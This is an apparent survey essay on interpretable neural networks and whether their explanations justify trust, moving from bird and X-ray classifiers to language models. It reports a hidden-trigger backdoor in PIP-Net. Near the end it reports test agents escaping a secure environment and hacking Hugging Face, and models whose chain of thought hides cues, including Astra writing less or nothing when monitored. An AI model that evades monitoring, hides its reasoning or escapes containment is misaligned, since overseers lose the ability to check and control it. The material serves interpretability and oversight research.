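For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the head to a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499 and the wing to a stored wing with a score of 4.392. If both prototypes kept their starting weight of 1, they would add about 10.9 points to the woodpecker total. A birdwatcher can judge whether the two heads look alike, whereas an ordinary heat map would show only that the head mattered. The network also adds up these same scores, so the explanation is faithful to the last stage of the computation. LIME's explanation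 is an approximation and is not guaranteed to be faithful in this way.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. The prototype version was more accurate in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. These results are for photographs cropped to the bird. The paper's main text contains no experiment in which people used the explanations.

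### Correcting a concept

A prototype network leaves the user to work out what a match is based on. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses concepts supplied in advance by experts. Its network first predicts these concepts from the image, then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. The researchers tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

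Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using two concepts, each also scored from 0 to 3:

$$\text{grade} = 0.6 \times \text{narrowing of the joint} + 0.4 \times \text{bone spurs}$$

For one X-ray, the model scores narrowing as 1 and spurs as 3. These scores add 0.6 and 1.2 to the grade, for a total of 1.8, which rounds to 2. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0. The grade falls to 0.6, which rounds to 1.

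The radiologist can also see which concepts are worth checking. If the narrowing score should have been 2 instead of 1, the original grade would have been 2.4, which still rounds to 2, so a busy radiologist could skip checking that score. Checking the concepts takes less effort than grading the knee from scratch, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance when this is the case.

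Koh and colleagues found that such corrections can help a great deal. On the X-rays, the typical error (root mean square error) fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade when they replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with the recorded values. No radiologist took part, since the corrections came from the dataset's labels. The bird results are also optimistic because they assume that nobody misjudges a wing colour and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Koh and colleagues say that more careful studies with people are needed to show that a radiologist and a model would do better together than either alone.

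On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than a standard network, with an error of 0.418 compared with 0.441. On birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent of photographs and the standard network 17.5 per cent. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched the species, the bottleneck's error rate was 48.2 per cent and the standard network's was 62.7 per cent. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the network is less likely to learn the background as a cue. This makes the model more trustworthy even if no one looks at the concepts.

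### Do the patches look alike to people?

A birdwatcher can use ProtoPNet's matches as a check only if patches score as similar when they look similar to people, and not otherwise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both conditions on bird classifiers in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*

The researchers first took photographs in which the network had matched a bird's head to a stored head. They then changed the pixels too slightly for anyone to see, which made the same prototype match the bird's stomach instead, sometimes with a higher score than before. The network still named the right species, but its explanation no longer made sense. Someone has to craft such a change on purpose, so we can learn little about ordinary use from this result alone.

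In the second experiment, which is closer to what might happen in a hospital, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files. They then tested the trained networks on photographs of those species in both compressed and uncompressed form. The two forms look almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed photographs, and accuracy fell too. The networks had learned to use traces of compression as a cue, but their explanations showed only pairs of bird patches, with nothing to suggest that compression mattered. An engineer inspecting a model that relied on one hospital's image format would likewise see no sign of it in the explanations. The paper presents these failures mainly through examples, so it shows that they happen but not how often.

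Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether the prototypes have to show birds at all. They replaced the stored patches in ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network, with patches from photographs of cars. In one case, the altered network's strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was that its eye resembled a headlight. Two of the three versions they tested lost between 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the smallest lost about seven. The best still identified 85.7 per cent of birds correctly.

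Anyone shown a headlight would know that something was wrong, but the substitution worked about as well with patches from bird species the classifier was never trained to recognise, which most users would not notice. Accuracy seems to depend on a prototype's position in the network's internal representation, and many different pictures can have nearly the same position. The picture the user sees is therefore weak evidence of what the network has matched.

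### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments with people on ProtoPNet, using *HIVE*, their method for testing visual explanations. The paper reports 19 studies with 50 online workers each. It compares ProtoPNet with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and with heat maps from Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, while BagNet is interpretable by design because it adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

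The workers judged bird photographs without seeing the species names, so that they would have to rely on the explanations. In one task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

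| Explanation | Believed the model when it was right | Believed the model when it was wrong | Picked the right answer out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly. For photographs it misclassified, the Grad-CAM score fell to 26.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype networks on misclassified photographs.

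ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, since people believed its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If the model is right on 80 per cent of photographs, roughly ProtoPNet's accuracy, then about 85 per cent of the predictions whose explanations convinced people would be right, and 70 per cent of the others. A novice who could identify fewer than 70 per cent of these birds unaided should therefore accept the model's answer either way. Someone who accepted the convincing predictions and rejected the rest would judge the model correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for someone who accepted them all.

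Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). Participants answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the difficulty was probably in judging the matches rather than in understanding decision trees. The study found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either, but the reported correlations and p-values imply only about ten data points, too few to show that agreement was absent.

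The experiment may understate what prototypes can do. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hiding the scores the network gives each match, and grouping prototypes by species, which many of these networks do not do. The participants also knew little about birds. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the originals too hard to follow. ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights, and ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision points. Ornithologists might cope better, but Kim and colleagues did not test any.

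Participants still valued the explanations. Once participants had learned how well they did, Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, they wanted 6.2 per cent higher accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9 per cent for high-risk ones. A hospital that followed this preference could choose a less accurate model for explanations that did not help its staff catch mistakes.

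### What a concept score carries besides its name

Concept bottlenecks label every score, so users do not have to guess what it refers to, as they do with a prototype match. But a score can also carry information that its label does not describe, which researchers call concept leakage.

It arises from how developers train the two halves of the network. In independent training, one half learns to predict the concepts and the other learns to predict the answer from their true values. In sequential training, the second half learns from the first half's predictions instead. In joint training, both halves learn at once by minimising

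$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(\hat{c}_{ij}, c_{ij}) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ measures error on the answer, $L_{C_j}$ measures error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. If $\lambda$ is small, the network gains by bending its concept scores to fit the answer.

Suppose that bone spurs appear in all knees of grades 2 and 3. A jointly trained network could give spurs a probability of 0.90 in grade 2 knees and 0.99 in grade 3 knees. Both round to "present", so its concept accuracy is perfect, but the second half of the network can use the difference to predict the grade. A radiologist who correctly confirms a spur in a grade 2 knee by changing 0.90 to 1.00 would push the predicted grade from 2 to 3, making the prediction wrong.

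*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the scores add to the plain yes/no values:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $c$ is the yes/no value and $\hat{c}$ is the score. If grades 2 and 3 are equally common among knees with spurs, knowing that there is a spur leaves one bit of uncertainty about the grade. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

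Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong signs of leakage in the knee X-ray task. They trained networks with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each network's error with that of a model given the true value of the same concept. The table gives the range of errors over the ten concepts and the error with all ten together.

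| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A network that predicts the grade from a single concept should do no better than a model given that concept's true value. The jointly trained networks all did better, and they did nearly as well with one concept as with ten, so they must have passed other information about the knee through a score labelled, for example, "bone spurs". The independently trained networks performed about as well as the model given true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that gives concept bottlenecks their intended benefits.

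The bottom row also helps explain why corrections are so effective. When the networks are given all ten true values, the error is only 0.16, so most of their error comes from misreading the X-ray, which a radiologist can correct.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see which part of a photograph each concept score depended on. The score for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not respond to the legs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence in the table, because they acknowledge that heat maps may be badly suited to this question, and other post-hoc explanations have failed in similar tests.

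Koh and colleagues had already found that, with $\lambda$ set to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Independent training gave the lowest error once every concept was corrected. But without corrections, the independently trained network misidentified 24.0 per cent of birds, against 19.9 per cent for joint training. A developer who considers only accuracy without corrections would therefore choose joint training, even though its error is higher once the concepts are corrected.

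### How far the repairs work

The simplest way to stop the leak in the spur example is to pass on only "present" or "absent". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts give no information about the answer, so a bottleneck without leakage should do no better than guessing. A network that passed on graded scores was highly accurate, which must have been due to leakage. With yes/no values, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

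Real tasks rarely come with a complete list of concepts, so closing the leak can also remove information the network needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the network to the bottleneck can substantially reduce its accuracy. A developer could add a side channel that also lets the image influence the answer directly. But Koh and colleagues warn that the user then can't correct a single concept cleanly, because the side channel may already reflect it.

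*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to avoid this choice by penalising, during training, the information that the concepts carry about the image, while preserving what they carry about the answer. The paper applies the penalty to six kinds of concept bottleneck on three image benchmarks, and reports higher accuracy, much less leakage and concept predictions at least as good as before. It also concludes that leakage harms a model's use of concepts far more than its detection of them, so high concept accuracy does not show that correcting the concepts will work.

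Another repair is for concepts that tend to occur together, as red wings and a red back might. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes networks that model these correlations explicitly, so correcting one concept can also change the estimates of others.

Developers need a reliable measure of leakage to know whether any of this has worked. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores, one for the extra information that concepts carry about the answer and one for the extra information they carry about each other. Zero means no leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the scores to four architectures, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 for extra information about the answer, and two more elaborate designs, CEM and ProbCBM, scored about twice as much. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017, but only because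 it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A buyer who chose by leakage score alone would therefore pick the only one of the four networks whose displayed concepts do not produce its answer.

Leakage is also hard to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to estimate it, and they validated it mainly on artificial data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a simpler method, similar to Margeloiu's experiment. It checks whether the model's values for the concepts least related to the answer predict that answer better than the true values do.

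Researchers have also improved prototype networks. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the user can tell that colour is what matters, which would be unclear from a single blue wing. Ma and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of existing prototype networks. The extra patches make a match easier to interpret, but in the JPEG experiment the user would still have seen only birds. Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet more robust by training it on altered images, with some loss of accuracy.

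PIP-Net, a later prototype network, was designed to reduce the mismatch with human vision. Early in training, it learns to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly, so that patches that look different to people should not count as similar. Its designers also intended it to abstain when an image resembles nothing it has learned. When Baniecki and Biecek tested PIP-Net on skin lesions and bone X-rays, they could not reproduce the designers' results on unfamiliar images. Their networks treated about 65 per cent of bird photographs as familiar medical images, and never abstained on the rest.

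They also showed that someone with control over training could plant a hidden trigger in PIP-Net. A small mark on an image then usually reversed the diagnosis, while the highlighted patches could still look like plausible medical evidence. The attack requires full access to the model and its data, so the result matters most to a hospital that gets its model from a supplier it cannot be sure it can trust. Inspecting the stored prototypes would not reveal the trigger, because the images used to display them do not contain it.

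Baniecki and Biecek argue from their attacks and earlier research, including HIVE, that interpretable designs can create a "false sense of security", but they did not measure this effect in people. They consider concept bottlenecks a better choice for secure uses, because an attacker cannot swap a labelled concept for a picture of a car, and a user could compare a suspicious concept with the image. When they wrote, nobody, including them, had tried the hidden-trigger attack on a concept bottleneck.

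### What new architectures promise and what they measure

Trust is still a standard reason for building such networks. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) include concept and prototype networks among five families of self-interpretable network. They list "User Trust Building" first among the applications, and describe building trust rather than calibrating it. They write that "clinicians need interpretable diagnostic features to trust these predictions".

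Researchers have made this kind of aim measurable in three recent designs. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) forces chosen layers to describe every input as a mixture of a few learned extremes, called archetypes. An image might be 70 per cent archetype 3 and 30 per cent archetype 8, and the next layer receives only that mixture. *SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) classifies recordings such as heartbeats and scores how much each moment contributed to the answer. *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) describes a text classifier that assigns each passage a numbered symbol from a learned set and logs the symbols as an audit trail.

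| Paper | Reason given for the design | What the paper offers as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wedenborg and colleagues | Demand for computations that are "transparent and trustworthy" | Little loss of performance, and comparisons with other ways of compressing the network's representations |
| Rehman and Mondal | The explanation must be part of the computation, "not a post-hoc approximation" | Accuracy, size, and agreement with the moments known to matter |
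| Liu | "True trust does not come from externally probing a black box" | Competitive accuracy on news headlines, and examples of logged symbols |

None of the three papers lists a test with users among its contributions. Liu makes the strongest claim about trust but offers the weakest support for it. In the paper's main example, the classifier labels a headline about a basketball final as sport, and the log shows symbol 227 twice in a row, with a confidence of 0.89 at the second step. The log may be an exact record, but a reader can't tell from it whether 227 stands for sport, championships or the name of a team.

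The Polytopal Neural Network has the same problem in a milder form. The next layer uses exactly the network's mixture weights, so Wedenborg and colleagues can fairly call them faithful. But the paper illustrates each archetype with the two training images nearest to it, and a user has to guess what those images have in common. Hoffmann's compressed photographs show how that guess can go wrong.

Rehman and Mondal's study of SEA-Net comes closest to testing the explanation itself. One of their datasets records which moments in each series determine the right answer, and they measured how highly the network ranks those moments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. SEA-Net scored 0.765, and the larger network it is based on scored 0.681. This shows that SEA-Net mostly relies on the right evidence, which matters for trust, but it doesn't show whether a technician who saw the marked moments would catch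 more of the network's errors. Rehman and Mondal also found that another common measure of explanation quality, AOPCR, changed by a factor of 4.9 when they altered only the amount of training, so developers cannot safely compare scores from different papers.

A test with people need not be expensive. Kim and colleagues paid 70 dollars for a study with 50 participants, and published their code so that others could reuse the design. They say the time and skill needed to plan the study and build an interface are greater obstacles than the cost. They also say the ideal study would involve experts doing their own work, which would take considerably more time and skill.

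## Does the argument carry over to large language models?

A bird classifier can only name a species, so a tester can count how often it names the right one. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text, and it can produce almost any output. People also use the same model for very different jobs. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's examples included preparing taxes, developing games and hunting for apartments (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, each job is a separate contract, and a good record on one is weak evidence about another. Nobody can list all the contracts in advance, so users often have to decide whether to rely on a model without any record of how well it does that kind of task.

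Many of these jobs also involve actions. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human help, for example by browsing websites or running code. OpenAI reported that Astra took under three minutes to finish a job search that would take a person five hours. Repeating the search to check the result would remove the benefit of delegating it, and by then an agent may already have sent the applications. Agents can also do harm unrelated to the quality of the result. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a secure environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The contract for an agent therefore has to include limits on its actions as well as the result it must achieve.

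With large language models, the person who inspects the model changes too. A judge can read a four-line rule list, but Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input). Companies often keep both private for their most powerful models, and few outsiders would have the expertise to use them. So a developer usually inspects the model, and users hear about the results. Jacovi and colleagues allow for trust based on an expert's opinion. But here the expert often works for the company that sells the model, so users also need some reason to believe that the company would publish a bad result.

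### Training a language model that people can read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build a language model that was readable from the start. They used transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a set of channels, which are numbers that pass from layer to layer. Neurons combine the numbers at one token, and attention heads copy numbers from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, every neuron can read from every channel, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections.

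1. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survived.
2. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations.
3. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it. It froze every other part at its average value, so that those parts no longer responded to the input. The parts that remain are called a circuit.
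4. They picked three circuits that looked simple and worked out by hand what each part did, which took about a day per circuit.

In one task the model has to close a quotation in Python code, where the closing mark must match the opening one, single or double. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One has a positive output for either kind of mark, and the other has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. It did the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen, and the model failed the task when the researchers deleted only the circuit.

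Another circuit bears more directly on trust. It determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head calls for two closing brackets if the average is above a cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is 0.07. A flat list of 20 tokens with one opening bracket averages 0.05, and a nested list of the same length with two opening brackets averages 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list of 200 tokens averages 0.01, so the model will write one closing bracket too few.

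Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list twice by putting a stray bracket in a comment before it. The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar capability. The argument for interpretability clearly works for a language model in this case, because the researchers learned on which inputs to distrust the model before anyone had counted its errors on them. A tester could have found the same weakness by trying long lists, but would have had less reason to try them.

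People who looked through all the pneumonia model's graphs found flaws they hadn't suspected, but Gao and colleagues had to choose a task before they could extract the circuit for it. They think they might be able to trace the quotation circuit without choosing the task first, because its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. They think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit.

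### What readability costs

When sparse and dense models predicted text equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. Making the weights sparser lowers capability. Making the model larger improves both capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest dense ones, and hope to reach the level of GPT-3, released in 2020. Rudin's claim that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy was mainly about tables of data, and for language the penalty is plainly large.

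To get around this, the researchers propose either studying readable models for patterns that also occur in ordinary ones or training a sparse model as a translation of a dense one. In an early test of the second idea, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and made the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark.

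Two studies from 2026 extend the work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people could understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 short rules describing those places. A good rule must cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the places where it doesn't. The score for a rule $f$ is

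$$\text{score}(f) = \min\big(\text{recovery}(f),\; 1 - \text{inverse}(f)\big)$$

where recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, and inverse is the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else. If restoring the weight where the rule applies repairs 90 per cent of the damage, and restoring it elsewhere repairs 20 per cent, the score is 0.8. The pass mark was 0.75. A rule that covered more than half the text failed automatically, since it would say too little.

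| Model | Weights whose rule passed on the text it came from | Weights whose rule held up on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models are far easier to explain than the dense ones. But an explanation can look much better on the examples it came from than on new text. In the table, the last model's figure falls from 12 per cent to almost nothing on new text. Even in the most readable of the four models, about six in seven nonzero weights have no reliable short explanation. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

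Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing model instead of training a sparse one. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros, so that each unit in between has only a few connections. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods, on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. They replaced every attention and neuron matrix only in the small GPT-2, and replaced one matrix at a time in the larger models. They mainly measured the number of connections, which may or may not track how well a person can follow the circuit.

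Models may also need less special design to be readable than researchers thought. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, discusses an announcement by the interpretability company Goodfire, which estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in an ordinary model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. (A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the estimate counts each direction, or pole, separately.) Mowshowitz calls the work solid but partly overstated, and Goodfire describes its audits as preliminary. The figure is not comparable with the 0.4 per cent in the table, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored single connections by a stricter test.

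### Who says these designs are for trust?

OpenAI's summary of the work by Gao and colleagues, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), gives better oversight and early warning of unsafe behaviour as aims. Gao and colleagues do not justify their models by users' trust, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* suggests that understanding how models choose their responses can give organisations "a level of trust" in them. Given the evidence from experiments with users, the researchers' aims are easier to defend, because their intended readers are specialists who can spend a day on each circuit.

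The people who build concept-bottleneck language models do make a claim about trust. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea behind the X-ray and bird networks to text. One layer of the model contains neurons trained to represent named concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The version that classifies text computes its answer from these neurons' scores. A short list of concepts doesn't contain all the information needed to write a sentence, so the version that writes text also uses unnamed neurons. The researchers trained the unnamed neurons not to reveal the concepts, because otherwise turning a concept up or down would have little effect on the text.

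They say the design makes language models more trustworthy, partly because people can detect and steer concepts such as toxicity. Steering gives a developer control, and Orgad and colleagues likewise class concept bottlenecks as a way to control a model's output. Steering is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a paragraph about tax law is correct. A concept score of 0.9 for "legal advice" doesn't measure whether the advice is right, and the unnamed neurons probably carry most of the information needed to judge that.

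### Signals from inside an ordinary model

Developers can also look in a model's activations for signs that an answer is unreliable, without changing the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher runs the model on many texts about cats and averages each neuron's activation. The three averages, say 0.8, 0 and 0.35, define a direction. Activations that point the same way on a new text suggest that the model is processing something about cats.

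To detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, researchers collect answers in which someone has marked the true and false parts. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the total predicts the marks:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

$h$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ is the list of fitted weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With activations of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, weights of 2, 0 and −1, and a constant of −0.5, the weighted sum plus the constant is 1.3, which $\sigma$ turns into a 79 per cent probability that the statement is false.

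In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes like this to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings differ when the model answers the same question several times, reached 0.71 and takes far more computing.

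How much this helps a user depends on how common the errors are. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 could catch 70 per cent of invented details while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of genuine ones. Suppose a long report contains 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them invented. The probe flags 160 details, of which 70 are invented. A reader who checks only those 160 can remove 70 of the 100 errors. About 3.6 per cent of the unflagged details are still wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all details before. This helps the reader decide where to look, provided they do not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a detail is genuine.

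A reader can use the flags without understanding the model. A probe's output is a confidence score computed from activations, with the same strengths and weaknesses as other confidence scores. Using it does not involve the third and fourth steps of the argument for interpretability, in which a person sees the reasoning and recognises what is wrong with it. So far, more detailed accounts of a model's internals have not justified their extra complexity on this kind of task. Astral Codex Ten reports that elaborate maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

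Major laboratories have changed their plans partly in response. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team does not think the tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

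The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes the natural language autoencoder, one of Anthropic's translation tools. One part turns a list of activations into an English description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, which favors descriptions that preserve information. A description can therefore read like a thought and still contain false details. Anthropic's developers can test such a tool on cases where they know the answer, but a user who is told that it found nothing has to trust the developers about how often it misses something.

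### Showing users a chatbot's internal activity

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed ordinary users this kind of information. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and then talk to it for ten minutes. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. About half the participants first saw a circular chart that predicted the chatbot's personality from its activations, including how sycophantic, toxic and prone to hallucination it would be. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

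To make the chart, the researchers had the model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached. They then subtracted the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other, which in this example gives a direction for empathy. The chart showed how far the activations for a participant's own instructions pointed along each direction.

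| After the chat | Saw the chart | Did not see it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 0.042 |
| Got the personality they wanted (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | 0.315 |
| Versions of the instructions written | 1.64 | 1.58 | 0.783 |

People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more, but they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour. The chatbots they ended up with also had predicted traits similar to those of people who didn't see it. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

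The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. The group that saw it had reported slightly higher trust at the start, and the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The researchers made ten comparisons of this kind from the questionnaires. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. They also did not compare people's trust with how well each chatbot behaved, so they could not tell whether any extra trust was deserved.

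Before seeing the chart, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the activations indicated. But the "actual" values were the chart's own predictions, and its direction for hallucination was the weakest of the eight. When the researchers tested that direction on instructions written to produce different amounts of hallucination, it explained only 34 per cent of the variation, against 73 to 90 per cent for empathy, toxicity and three others. One participant's use of the chart fits the argument for interpretability. This person had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart showed them as a low priority, and then caught the chatbot giving false information.

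The researchers suggest that the task was too easy, since most reasonable instructions produce an acceptable supportive chatbot, and that people may need practice with the chart. Both explanations are plausible but untested. For now, the result resembles the experiments on apartment prices, where people valued information about a model without using it.

### The model's written reasoning as an explanation

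Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. It is the only account of a model's working that people can read without special tools. The chain of thought needs to be faithful if someone is reading it to find out whether a model relied on a spurious cue or whether an agent is about to break a rule. Faithfulness matters little to someone who is only checking an argument, like the students with the LSAT questions.

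Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

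At those rates, reasoning that looks clean is weak reassurance. Suppose a model relies on some improper cue in 20 per cent of its answers and mentions the cue a quarter of the time. Among answers whose reasoning mentions no cue, the share that relied on one is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 16\%$$

so a careful reader's estimate should fall only from 20 to 16 per cent. A mention of the cue, on the other hand, is strong evidence that the model used it. The experiment may make reasoning look less faithful than it is on hard problems. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may not be able to solve a long problem without its written steps.

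OpenAI's summary of the sparse-circuit work similarly says that models' written reasoning seems informative about behaviour such as deception, but calls relying on it fully "a brittle strategy". Measurements from 2026 support the warning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests, on more than 13,000 tasks, of whether models can alter their written reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent.

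These figures measure an ability, not how often Astra's reasoning misleads anyone in ordinary use. But developers could once count on a model being unable to edit its reasoning, and that safeguard is much weaker in Astra. When testers told Astra they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning at all, and the record contained only the commands it ran. Bensinger adds that Astra cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

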